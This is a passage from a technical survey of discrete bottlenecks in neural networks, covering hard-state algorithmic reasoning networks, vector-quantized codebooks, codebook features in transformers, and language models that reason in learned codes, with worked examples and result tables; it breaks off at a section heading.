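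Even without error correction, the best of several training runs, which Altabaa and colleagues selected for its score, solved 99.98% of the larger test graphs. They found 40 mistakes in its answers to 23,000 problems with 128 variables. In 30 cases the feed-forward part had miscalculated, in nine the first layer had attended to the wrong variable, and in one the second layer had fetched the wrong value. Running the network for extra steps did not repair these mistakes. It had trained only on correct states, so training had never required it to check existing values.

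### Slots without a target

The loss leaves a gap in the bottleneck because at step t it covers only variables of depth t or less. The value slots of deeper variables should still hold "empty", but the loss does not enforce this. Each slot can take any of 25 symbols (the 23 numbers, "empty", and a symbol for tokens that have no value), so it can carry up to log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. If 28 of 128 variables have given values, the other 100 slots could carry 464 bits from step 1 to step 2 while the loss stayed at zero. Rounding would not remove this information, because it would all be in hard states.

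A network can have such a channel without learning to use it. Discrete states allow *teacher forcing*, a training method in which each step receives the correct state instead of the network's own prediction. If the correct state has "empty" in the unused slots, anything the network writes there during training disappears before the next step. No later loss can then train the network to write useful information in those slots, although they could still carry it at test time.

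Because this target is missing, the value loss doesn't train the network to write "empty" either, so at test time the network may put an arbitrary number in a slot that always held "empty" in training. The high scores suggest that this did little harm.

To close the gap, designers could add "empty" as the target for deeper variables, which would discourage other symbols without ruling them out. Alternatively, the program that runs the network could work out the depths from the equations and reset every deeper slot to "empty" between steps. This would remove the channel regardless of the weights.

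### Finite states and hard attention

The arithmetic network chooses symbols between steps but uses ordinary attention within each step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, made the attention discrete as well. Their network executes graph algorithms, and each node and edge holds one state from a finite list.

*Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, a Yandex Research web page about the method, illustrates it with breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node and records, for each node, the neighbour that led to it. Nodes need two states, "discovered" and "not discovered", and edges need two, "pointer" and "not a pointer". At first, only the starting node is "discovered". At each step, every node scores its neighbours and receives a message from the one with the highest score. A feed-forward network combines this message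 with the node's own state, and a linear layer picks the new state. An undiscovered node with a discovered neighbour should attend to that neighbour and become discovered, and the edge between them should become a pointer. Edges update similarly.

Receiving one message instead of a weighted mixture matters for large graphs. Suppose the right neighbour's score is 5 higher than all the others. Softmax then gives it e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other neighbour. With 15 other neighbours it receives 91% of the total weight, but with 1,599 it receives only 8%. Hard attention gives it all the weight in both cases. A mixture would also be continuous, so it could reveal how many neighbours are in each state, whereas a single message can reveal only its sender's state.

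### A restricted path for numbers

Many algorithms use numbers that a small set of states cannot represent, such as road lengths. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova keep these numbers outside the states and restrict how the network can read and change them.

For each edge, the network receives one bit indicating whether its number is the smallest (or largest) among the edges leading to the same node. This bit affects only the attention score, and the number itself never enters a message or a state. Breadth-first search uses the nodes' index numbers to break ties this way, so an undiscovered node picks the discovered neighbour with the smallest index.

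To change the numbers, the network can switch three actions on or off according to the current states: "inc" adds 1, "keep" retains the old number, and "push" sends a number along an edge:

```
new node number = inc + keep × old number
                  + sum over incoming edges of (push × edge number)

new edge number = inc + keep × old number
                  + push × number of the sending node
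```

Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, adds edge lengths to distances. If node A is at distance 3 and the edge from A to B has length 2, the edge can keep its 2 while A pushes its 3 to the edge, so the edge holds 5. The edge then pushes 5 to B, which drops its old number. The network learns when to perform each action but does not have to learn addition.

These numbers give information a second path between steps, and a single number could hold a lot of it. But the network can use little of that capacity because it cannot write arbitrary values and can read only comparisons. Training also penalizes the squared difference between these numbers and those of the reference algorithm.

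### Gumbel-softmax and teacher forcing

Hard choices are difficult to train because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice the same, and the gradient is then zero. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use *Gumbel-softmax*, which replaces each hard choice during training with a soft one that gradually becomes hard. For options with scores l₁ to l_k, it computes the weights

y_i = exp((l_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((l_j + g_j) / τ)

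Here g_i is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Each option has the highest score after noise is added with the same probability that an ordinary softmax would give it, so the network can try different options. The temperature τ controls how soft the choice is. Without the noise, two options with scores 2 and 1 would get weights of 58% and 42% at τ = 3, while at τ = 0.01 the better one would get nearly all the weight. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova lowered τ from 3.0 to 0.01 over the course of training, by the same factor at every update. After training, the network takes the option with the highest score.

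The soft choices matter most inside a step. The new states have targets, but no target specifies which neighbour a node should attend to or which actions to apply to the numbers. The network has to learn these choices from their effect on the states and numbers that do have targets, so a gradient has to pass through the choices.

Teacher forcing trains the discrete network on correct inputs at every step from the start, so no gradient has to travel back through a long series of steps. ForgetNet could not rely on this method because its soft predictions at test time would differ from the true hints used in training. For example, a pointer of 0.97 to one node and 0.03 to another is not the same input as 1 and 0, even though both indicate the right node. A hard choice turns both into the same symbol, so the discrete network receives exactly the same kind of input at test time as in training,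 as long as it makes no mistakes.

The method gives the network no practice in recovering from errors. After one wrong symbol, the network may face a combination of states that never occurs in a correct run. Altabaa and colleagues address this problem by deliberately corrupting values, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova depend on the network learning every transition exactly.

### Perfect scores at 1,600 nodes

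Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested six algorithms from SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark with much larger test graphs than CLRS. They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes for 1,000 updates, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The table compares their results on 1,600-node graphs with those of the Pointer Graph Network, the better of two continuous baselines. The results are averages over five training runs. Eccentricity, the greatest distance from a given node to any other, has a single answer for each graph.

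| Algorithm | Baseline, correct nodes | Baseline, fully correct graphs | Discrete network, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | – | 83.0% | 100% |

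The discrete network also scored 100% at every smaller size. A single network trained on all six algorithms, with separate encoders and decoders for each, did equally well. On the 64-node graphs of CLRS, the discrete network again scored 100%, while G-ForgetNet reached 74.3% on depth-first search.

To test whether the discrete states were responsible, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed them and kept the rest of the design, including the separate path for numbers. This network did no better than the baselines on any task. They give no figures for the drop on each task. The opposite test, discrete states without a separate path for numbers, would make little sense, because reducing edge lengths to a short list of states would lose their exact values.

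Two features of the set-up made the tasks easier. The network did not have to decide when to stop, since it ran for as many steps as the reference algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also changed some of the benchmark's hints. For depth-first search, they removed hints that describe the graph as a whole, which their design does not support.

### Checking every transition

A network with a perfect test score may still fail on a graph outside the test set. If it has finitely many states and uses hard attention, one can check whether it ever fails by trying every possible transition.

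In breadth-first search with one attention choice per node, a node's new state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, which depends only on the sender's state. With two node states, there are 2 × 2 = 4 cases. An edge's new state depends on its current state and on what its two ends contribute. Each end contributes nothing if the other end did not attend to it, and otherwise one of two messages, depending on its state. With two edge states and three possible contributions from each end, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. These 22 cases cover the updates of ordinary nodes and edges in a graph of any size.

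The attention choice needs a separate check, because a node in a large graph can have any number of neighbours. Comparing scores for pairs of states is enough. For breadth-first search, an undiscovered node's attention score must be higher for a discovered neighbour than for an undiscovered one. The bit for the smallest number must also raise the score for every pair of states, so that it breaks ties correctly. Actions on numbers also depend on the finite states, so one can list and check them in the same way.

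If the initial states and every transition are correct, the states after any number of steps are also correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks by hand and concluded that they execute the intended algorithms on graphs of any size. This guarantee applies only to the weights they checked. They do not claim that every training run will produce a correct network, although in their experience the method was robust to changes in the training settings.

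This kind of check can catch errors that a bottleneck alone permits, such as computing s × 2^(c−1) instead of s × c in the running example. If s and c are hard digits and the next step receives nothing else, there are only 100 pairs to try, and s = 7 with c = 3 would expose the mistake.

Finite states are not enough for such a proof if attention remains soft. Altabaa and colleagues ran their network on all 23³ = 12,167 combinations of three values to study how it adds. But soft attention can mix in a little information from every other position, so the same three values may produce slightly different vectors in different problems. The 12,167 runs therefore do not cover every input the feed-forward part can receive.

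Hard attention also limits what the network can compute. A node that receives only one message cannot average over its neighbours in a single step, which ordinary attention does easily. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova acknowledge that their design cannot perform some of the CLRS algorithms at one step per hint.

### Discrete states without hints

The perfect scores came from networks trained with a target for every state at every step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained networks on the final output alone, but only for breadth-first search, which needs few steps and few states. They searched over the number of states, the sizes of the training graphs, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but no network achieved a perfect validation score.

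When given k node states, the best networks tended to use them to label each node's distance from the start, whereas the intended algorithm only marks nodes as discovered or not. Most of their correct pointers were within the first k layers of the graph. Beyond that, the networks ran out of labels and their updates no longer resembled breadth-first search, so the procedure worked on small graphs but could not work on graphs with longer distances.

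The finite list limited how much each state could hold, but without hints, nothing gave the states their intended meanings. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest searching for networks that score perfectly in validation with as few states as possible. For breadth-first search, they argue that two node states and two edge states allow so few alternatives that a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would imply a general solution. They did not find such a network in their experiments.

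### Discrete insertion sort

After finding that the standard CLRS network did not follow insertion sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete approach to that algorithm. Their network arranges the numbers in a chain, where each position exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Each position also holds one of six states that describe its role in the algorithm: the left element of the current comparison (i), the right element (k), the element the algorithm started inserting from (j), the next such element, both j and k, or no role.

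For example, in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order and the algorithm has to insert the 3. The network compares 6 with 3 and swaps them, then compares 4 with 3 and swaps those. The roles i and k move one position left after each swap. The network then compares 2 with 3 and doesn't need to swap them, so the inner loop ends and the roles move right to begin inserting the 7.

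Each link in the chain carries a bit that gives the result of comparing its two numbers, so the network does not learn to compare them. It learns a gate for each direction of each link, which controls whether a position takes its neighbour's number. The numbers at i and k swap if both gates between them are open, and every number stays where it is if all gates are closed.

Most roles can move using information from adjacent positions, but the end of the inner loop affects positions far from the comparison. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a *virtual node*, which gathers information from all links at each step and sends the result to every position. The network computes the node's vector from scratch at each step, so the vector cannot carry hidden information between steps.

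With teacher forcing on lists of 16 numbers, the network learned to sort perfectly. It also sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers, and its roles were correct throughout. Sorting a random list of 128 numbers takes 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the network applied the same rule correctly over far longer runs than it had seen in training.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos got this result only when they also trained the virtual node to predict whether the inner loop continues or ends. When they removed this target but still supervised roles and numbers, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. The virtual node had access to the information about whether the loop continues, and the correct roles at the next step depended on it, but the network did not reliably learn to extract it. One possible reason is that most steps continue the loop, so a network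 that always predicts "continue" gets most roles right.

The network without the extra target may have learned more than its score of 0% suggests. Sorting 16 numbers takes about 75 decisions to continue or end a loop. A network that made each decision correctly 95% of the time would get all of them right for only about 2% of lists. Mylonas and Spyropoulos report only the share of fully sorted lists for this comparison, so the network may have been nearly right at most steps or wrong at many.

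The successful network also has weaker structural guarantees than Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's. Its attention is soft, so checking a finite list of transitions would not prove that it sorts lists of any length. The virtual node has to pick out the relevant comparison among 30 directed links in a list of 16 numbers and 254 in a list of 128, and its focus could weaken on much longer lists. Each state also has spare capacity, because its four-bit code allows 16 values for six roles. This leaves room for 1.42 extra bits at each position, although teacher forcing does not reward the network for using them.

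### How much of the algorithm was built in

All three networks had a list of states with fixed meanings and correct targets for intermediate steps. They differ in how much else the designers supplied:

| Network | Also built in | Left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | A number of steps that grows with the depth of the graph | Where to find the parents' values, and how to add, subtract and multiply them |
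| Graph algorithms | The number of steps, comparisons between numbers, and actions that increment, move and add them | Which neighbour to attend to, how states change, and when to use each action |
| Insertion sort | The chain of neighbours, all comparisons, and a target for the end of each inner loop | When to swap two numbers, and how the roles move |

Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe this as a trade-off, because building in more knowledge makes execution more reliable but requires the designer to know more of the solution in advance. Their network had little to learn beyond the control rules. The arithmetic network had to learn to calculate, and 30 of the 40 errors in its best version without error correction were calculation errors. The other two networks avoided most errors of this kind because ordinary program code compared the numbers and, in the graph algorithms, also added them.

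## Vector quantization with learned codebooks

The discrete networks described so far need a designer to list every symbol in advance. When no such list exists, a network can learn one. *Vector quantization* replaces a hidden vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the *codebook*, and passes on only that entry. Like a predefined list, the codebook limits the state to a fixed number of bits, but the designer doesn't choose what its entries mean.

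### Nearest-entry lookup and its gradient

The standard method is the one that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) for compressing images and speech. An encoder turns the input into a vector z. The codebook holds K vectors of the same length, e₁ to e_K, and the network looks up the closest one:

```
k   = the j with the smallest ||z - e_j||
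z_q = e_k
```

The later layers receive z_q and never see z.

As with other hard choices, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The *straight-through* method gets around this by copying the gradient at z_q back to z unchanged, as if the lookup had not happened. The copy is only a good approximation while z and its entry are close, as *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) points out, so training includes two terms that pull them together:

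L = L_task + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β ‖z − sg[e_k]‖²

Here sg means "treat as a constant". The middle term, the *codebook loss*, moves the chosen entry towards z. The last term, the *commitment loss*, moves z towards the entry and stops the encoder's outputs from growing without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and got similar results for values from 0.1 to 2. One can also drop the codebook loss and instead set each entry to a running average of the vectors assigned to it (*Generative Models*, 2026).

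Suppose a codebook has three entries in two dimensions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (3, 3). If the encoder outputs z = (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances are 0.13 to A, 1.13 to B and 12.13 to C, so the later layers receive the nearest entry, (1, 0). Another input that gives z = (0.8, 0.2) also selects A, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.2 is lost.

Now suppose the task loss has gradient (3, −3) at z_q. To keep the sum short, treat z as a parameter that training can change directly, with a step size of 0.1:

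| Vector | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (0.8, 0.3) | (3, −3) from the task, (−0.1, 0.15) from commitment | (0.51, 0.585) |
| A | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.6) from the codebook loss | (0.96, 0.06) |
| B | (0, 1) | None | (0, 1) |
| C | (3, 3) | None | (3, 3) |

After the update from the copied gradient, the squared distance from z is 0.48 to A and 0.43 to B, so the same input selects B on the next pass.

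From the first update, the forward pass replaces each vector with a single codebook entry, which matters for leakage. Van den Oord and colleagues also tried a soft lookup that blends entries and gradually hardens. When they trained the model this way from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the blending, so no real quantization took place.

### Entries that the network never uses

C received no gradient in the example, and it won't receive one unless some input is closer to it than to A or B. In many trained networks, most codebook vectors end up unused, like C.

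Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, trace part of the problem to scale. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖z − e_j‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·e_j + ‖e_j‖²

The quantizer replaces the encoder output z with the nearest codebook entry e, where the squared distance is ‖z‖² − 2z·e + ‖e‖². The first term is the same for every entry. If the entries are much longer than z, the last term dominates and the quantizer picks the shortest entry whatever the input is. If they are much shorter, the middle term dominates, so the choice depends on the direction of z and many entries get used. The encoder also keeps changing during training, and unused entries are not updated to match.

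Their main remedy is to periodically cluster a sample of recent encoder outputs and restart the codebook from the cluster centres. They also normalised the encoder's outputs and raised the codebook's learning rate tenfold. The table shows results for a speech recogniser with a quantized layer in the middle. All the modified versions include normalisation. "Codes in use" is the perplexity of the code choices, which is the effective number of equally common codes.

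| Training method | Codes in use | Bits | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 4.0 | 16.9% |
| Faster codebook learning | 151 | 7.2 | 13.1% |
| Running averages | 62 | 5.9 | 10.5% |
| Re-clustering | 393 | 8.6 | 10.4% |
| Re-clustering and faster learning | 574 | 9.2 | 9.8% |
| No quantization | – | – | 11.6% |

Models with more codes generally made fewer errors, though 62 codes learned with running averages did better than 151 learned without them. The best quantized model also did better than the one without quantization. Łańcucki and colleagues had switched off other forms of regularization, so the bottleneck probably reduced overfitting that normal training would have reduced too.

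A codebook's capacity can exceed the number of codes used on test data, because an unusual input may select a previously unused entry. Deleting the unused entries after training makes that number a firm limit.

### Capacity of single codes, groups and subsets

Like any hard state, a single code from a codebook of K entries carries at most log₂ K bits, however long the vectors are. If a state consists of M codes, each with its own codebook or all sharing one, the limit is M log₂ K. If the network selects k different entries and adds them up, order does not matter, and the limit is the logarithm of the number of possible subsets:

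log₂ [K! / (k! (K − k)!)]

| State | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10 | 3.3 bits |
| 2 codes from 10 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 code from 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 15 codes from a shared codebook of 30 | 74 bits |
| Any 8 of 10,000, summed | 91 bits |
| Any 100 of 10,000, summed | 804 bits |
| A 32 × 32 grid of codes from 512 | 9,216 bits |

Doubling the codebook size K adds one bit per code, while doubling the number of codes M doubles the total capacity. In the running example, one code from a codebook of ten can hold the sum s. Two codes can hold a and b themselves, which is all the parallel network needs.

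The last row is the size van den Oord and colleagues used for 128 × 128 pixel photographs. It is about one forty-third of the original data, yet the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. Even three codes, each chosen from 512 options (27 bits in total), preserved much of the room layout in video game frames. A state made of discrete codes can therefore pass on most of its input.

### Codebooks inside a language model

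In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added vector quantization to every layer of existing transformers and then fine-tuned them. They placed a codebook on the output of each attention head, each feed-forward block, or both. Each codebook replaces its input vector with the sum of the k entries most similar to it by cosine similarity.

Each codebook quantizes a layer's output before that output is added to the residual stream, so information already in the stream can bypass any later codebook. Tamkin and colleagues kept the residual connections because deep networks are hard to train without them.

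Information from other positions, by contrast, can enter only through an attention head, so in a model with a codebook on every head, all of it must pass through a codebook. But the codebooks' combined capacity is very large. The largest model had 24 layers with 16 heads each. With eight codes per head, which carry up to 91 bits, each position could receive up to 24 × 16 × 91 = 34,944 bits, more than twice the 16,384 bits in one of its hidden vectors.

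That model has 410 million parameters, and the table gives its accuracy at predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles. The bit counts are for the default setting, in which every codebook has 10,000 entries.

| Codebooks in each layer | Capacity per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.5% |
| One per attention head, 8 codes each | 1,456 bits | 46.7% |
| One per attention head, 64 codes each | 8,866 bits | 48.4% |
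| One on the feed-forward part, 100 codes | 804 bits | 42.5% |
| 16 on the feed-forward part, 64 codes each | 8,866 bits | 48.5% |

Accuracy rose with capacity at both locations. An ordinary transformer with 160 million parameters scored 46.8%, so using eight codes per head lowers accuracy about as much as using a smaller model. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, eight codes per head lowered accuracy less, from 59.3% to 57.9%.

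Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits and followed by one of ten permitted successors. Some codes detected a particular state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. To test whether the codes affect the output, they replaced one state's codes with another's in the feed-forward layers, and the predicted next digit shifted almost entirely to what the other state would produce. Changing a single feed-forward layer had much less effect, so several layers held copies of the state.

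The model they examined, which passed on one code at each attention head and each feed-forward layer, was also much worse at the task. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without codebooks and 96.4% with codebooks on the attention heads alone. Most codebook entries were unused. In the first feed-forward layer, only 11 of 10,000 were active, and those responded to individual digits. Starting with smaller codebooks gave lower accuracy, which suggests that spare entries help during training even if the final network doesn't use them.

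In the Wikipedia model, the researchers looked for codes that were active throughout passages on one topic and switched them on while the model wrote. They could replace one of the eight codes at each affected head or all eight:

| Topic | Texts mentioning it, no change | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
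| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes influence what the model writes, but steering shows only whether adding a code has an effect. A model could respond to a topic code and still keep the same information elsewhere. Replacing all eight codes also deletes what the head was passing on, so part of the larger effect may come from removing competing information.

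### Discrete messages and generalization

*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) proposed quantization for a different reason, to give the parts of a network a common vocabulary. In many networks, parts such as the nodes of a graph network or the positions of a transformer exchange messages. If all parts draw their messages from one shared codebook, each part still receives familiar messages in a new situation. To keep the vocabulary expressive, the method splits each message into G segments and replaces each segment with one of L codes, which allows L^G different messages.

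They support this with a bound on how far an average over n training examples can differ from the true average. For a quantity between −1 and 1, the difference stays below

√[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

with probability 1 − δ. For continuous messages with m entries, m ln(4√(nm)) takes the place of G ln L, and another term grows with the network's sensitivity to noise. With 15 segments, 30 codes, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the discrete bound is 0.05. For continuous messages with 100,000 entries it is above 7, which is no limit at all for a quantity between −1 and 1.

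With a bound that large, this proof cannot show whether continuous messages generalize well or badly. Both bounds also assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they do not cover the new situations that motivated the method, and evidence that it works there has to come from experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how five objects move on a grid, then tested them with two or three objects. Quantizing the networks' messages improved the predictions. The quantized network also scored higher on all eight Atari games tested, where test sequences started at a different point in the game than in training. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) on five games. The largest proportional gains were in Pong, from 0.14 to 0.30, and Space Invaders, from 0.05 to 0.08.

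In a transformer answering questions about simple shapes, quantizing the output of attention in the last two layers with eight segments raised accuracy from 76.0% to 88.0% on questions about two objects and from 57.3% to 62.7% on questions about three. Accuracy rose by only one point on questions about a single object, which need little communication. With one segment, results varied widely between runs, so the capacity of a message needs to suit the task.

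Quantizing the combined message that a node receives worked much better than quantizing the individual links before combining them. Looking up the nearest codebook entry also worked better than Gumbel-softmax, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used for their predefined states.

In all these networks, each part adds the quantized message to its own continuous state, which passes on unchanged. The codebook limits the information that passes between parts, but not the information each part keeps from one step to the next. The networks were also trained only on their tasks, with no target for what any message should mean.

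### Codes without a consistent meaning

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch et al., 2024) tests whether such codes acquire meaning by themselves. It studies IRIS, an agent, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS describes each frame with several codes from a codebook of 512 and learns to predict the next frame's codes.

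For each code in a frame, they used Grad-CAM to find the part of the image most closely tied to it, and cut that part out. If a code stood for water, for example, its cut-outs should all show water. They then used a separate image network to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were to one another. For most codes, the cut-outs were barely more similar than ones chosen at random. A few codes did track something recognisable, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory.

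The measurement is imperfect because the image network had learned from photographs rather than game graphics, and about 90% of the Grad-CAM maps were blank, so the researchers dropped them. But the published cut-outs also look inconsistent. Their explanation applies beyond this agent. The encoder is deep enough for every code to depend on the whole image, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from all the codes together, so nothing in training pushes one code to represent one object.

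This is compatible with the findings of Tamkin and colleagues, who selected codes that looked meaningful before comparing them with neurons on ordinary text. They also found codes with no discernible pattern. A codebook can contain meaningful entries, but a designer cannot assume that any given entry is meaningful.

### Language models that reason in learned codes

Several recent language models reason in learned codes instead of words. Because each code is a new token in the vocabulary, the models can train on whole sequences in parallel, which is difficult when each latent vector depends on the one before.

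In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a codebook of 1,024 entries to compress every 16 tokens of a written solution into one code. At 15 bits per token, 16 tokens could hold up to 240 bits, while the code holds 10. They then fine-tuned Llama models on solutions in which codes replaced varying amounts of the opening text.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced all of the solution text with codes. They turned each written solution into an image, encoded the image with a network built for reading documents, and quantized the result with a codebook of 10,000 entries. The language model learned to generate these codes followed by the answer, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning.

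| Method | Model and test | Answer only | Learned codes | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, some text replaced | Llama 8B, seven math tests | 9.6% | 37.9% | 33.4% |
| Su and colleagues, all text replaced | Llama 8B, seven math tests | 9.6% | 15.0% | 33.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 27.4% | 62.2% | 83.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B, MATH-500 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |

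Codes helped when the model could finish its reasoning in words, but without any words, accuracy fell well below that of written reasoning. The true gap in the last two rows is probably larger, because only the models with codes had reinforcement learning. Before it, they scored 47.4% and 39.8%. The coded reasoning was far shorter, though, at about 6.5 codes on GSM8K compared with 120 tokens for written reasoning.

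Chang and colleagues did not close the gap by enlarging the codebook. Accuracy rose as they went from 2,500 to 10,000 entries, then levelled off up to 40,000.

*CIRF* combines learned codes with text. Lee, Shen and colleagues (2026) split each written solution into steps, converted each step into a vector, and subtracted the solution's average vector to remove its subject matter. They then quantized the vectors with a clustering method that starts by giving every code an equal share of the steps. The language model learned to write a code for each step, followed by the step's result in ordinary text.

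The codes came to stand for types of operation, such as addition (whether of peaches or dollars), subtraction, multiplication and division, or choosing an answer. In the running example, a code would record "add", and the 7 would stay in the text. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.2%. It fell by 6.5 points when Lee and colleagues removed the less useful results and by 16.5 points when they removed more.

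They also report that the codes alone were enough for a correct answer in over 70% of examples. An addition code does not specify which numbers to add, so in those cases the model must have taken the numbers from the question and calculated in hidden states that the codes do not capture. The models of Su and colleagues and Chang and colleagues could do the same, since the answer can also attend to the question.

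Lee and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both report large gains over continuous latent reasoning, but their baselines look weak. CODI scored 25.5% in one comparison and 7.3% in the other, while Cui and colleagues measured 55.6% for it with a much smaller Llama model.

Codes can also work well without assigned meanings. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds reserved tokens to the vocabulary and lets the model develop its own use for them, guided at first by the written solution. The model matched the accuracy of written reasoning on MATH-500, and it used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens across the paper's tests. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a person could follow the codes.

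### Attaching step labels to entries

A finite code does not necessarily have a known meaning. The ten entries of a codebook could stand for the ten possible sums in scrambled order, in which case a simple table would translate them. But they could also stand for a − b, or for mixed groups, with one entry covering both "sum 7 with a even" and "sum 2 with a odd". In either of those cases, the entry alone would not determine the sum.

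Researchers can label the codes after training. Van den Oord and colleagues compared 128 speech codes with the phonemes being spoken and gave each code its most frequent phoneme. These labels were right 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. This accuracy is striking for a network trained without phoneme labels, but a display of these labels would still be wrong about half the time. About three codes share each phoneme, and the choice among them can carry information that the label omits.

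Van den Oord and colleagues add that a code's meaning may depend on the codes before it. The same code could mean 7 after one code and 2 after another, which a fixed table would miss. Swapping the code into several contexts would expose the problem, because if its label is correct, the answer should change as the label predicts in every context.

Another option is to train a decoder that translates codes into text. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the decoder recovered 40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60 and the final sum, but called Eliza "Ethan" and invented "extra comic pays". They also rewarded the model when a second language model could solve the problem from the decoded steps, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. This reward is a weak check on the steps because the second model also saw the question and could ignore the steps.

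If the training data include the correct steps, a designer can assign the labels from the start. Give each entry one value of the step, and turn the distances into probabilities:

p(j | z) = exp(−‖z − e_j‖²) / Σ_i exp(−‖z − e_i‖²)

The step loss is then −log p(correct entry | z). In the expansion given earlier, ‖z‖² cancels, so the score of each entry is 2 z·e_j − ‖e_j‖², a linear readout of z with weights 2e_j and constant −‖e_j‖². The nearest entry always has the highest score, so the later layers receive exactly the entry that the readout ranks first, as in the networks with predefined symbols.

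For z = (0.8, 0.3), the scores are 0.6 for A, −0.4 for B and −11.4 for C. If A is the correct step, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If C is correct, the loss is about 12, and its gradient pulls C strongly towards z even though the lookup did not choose C. Labels therefore also prevent entries from going unused, as long as every step value occurs in the training data.

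## What remains undetermined once the bypass is closed

Even if every bypass is closed and each supervised state is a hard symbol with an assigned meaning, the network can still produce the wrong symbol for an unfamiliar input or compute the wrong result from the right symbols.

### Counting what training leaves open

Suppose a network reads a word problem containing two numbers from 0 to 22, holds the numbers in two supervised states, and adds them modulo 23. If each of the 23 × 23 = 529 pairs can appear in 100 wordings, there are 52,900 possible inputs. The network is trained on 10 wordings of each of 500 pairs, or 5,000 inputs.

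Without a bottleneck, the answer can depend on any detail of the wording. Training determines the answer for the 5,000 inputs it includes, but the losses allow any of 23 answers for each of the other 47,900. With a bottleneck, the adding step receives only the two numbers. As long as the states are correct, all 100 wordings of "8 and 20" give it the same input, so one training example determines the answer for all of them. Only the answers for the 29 pairs missing from training remain undetermined.

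| Design | Cases left open | Functions that fit the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 47,900 inputs | 23^47,900 |
| Bottleneck, correct states | 29 pairs | 23^29 |

Picking one function from the first row takes about 217,000 bits of information, and from the second row 131 bits.

These figures count the functions that training allows; they don't predict which one the network will learn. Networks tend to learn some functions more readily than others, and one without a bottleneck may handle new wordings well. The count also requires hard states, because if the states leaked information about the wording, the adding step's output could depend on it, and training would again leave the outputs for all 47,900 inputs undetermined.

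The 29 missing pairs matter more when a problem has many steps. If the numbers are random, a chain of ten additions includes at least one missing pair about 43% of the time. But this gap is easy to close. Randomly drawn problems cover all 529 pairs after about 3,600 examples on average, and a designer can also test every pair directly, as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did with their network's transitions. A designer can't test every real wording this way, because there is no complete list of them.

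### Wrong states on unfamiliar inputs

The count of 29 assumes that the network reads all 52,900 inputs correctly, but the step loss checks only 5,000 of them. On any other input, the network might put any of the 529 pairs in its states. The familiar pairs will almost certainly include every possible sum, so the network can produce any answer by putting a suitable wrong pair in its states. Without the assumption that the states are correct, the bottleneck allows as many functions from input to answer as before.

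Closing the bypass changes where errors can occur. The adding step is correct on familiar pairs, so any wrong answer on one must come from a wrong state. If the network misreads 1% of the 45,000 new wordings of familiar pairs, at most 450 of those answers will be wrong, and each will come with a wrong number in the states that a person could notice. In a network with a bypass, the answer can be wrong even when the states are correct.

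Checking the states on new wordings is therefore a useful test in its own right. The tester needs to know the correct states for those inputs, because they can't be inferred from correct answers alone.

### Reasoning shortcuts

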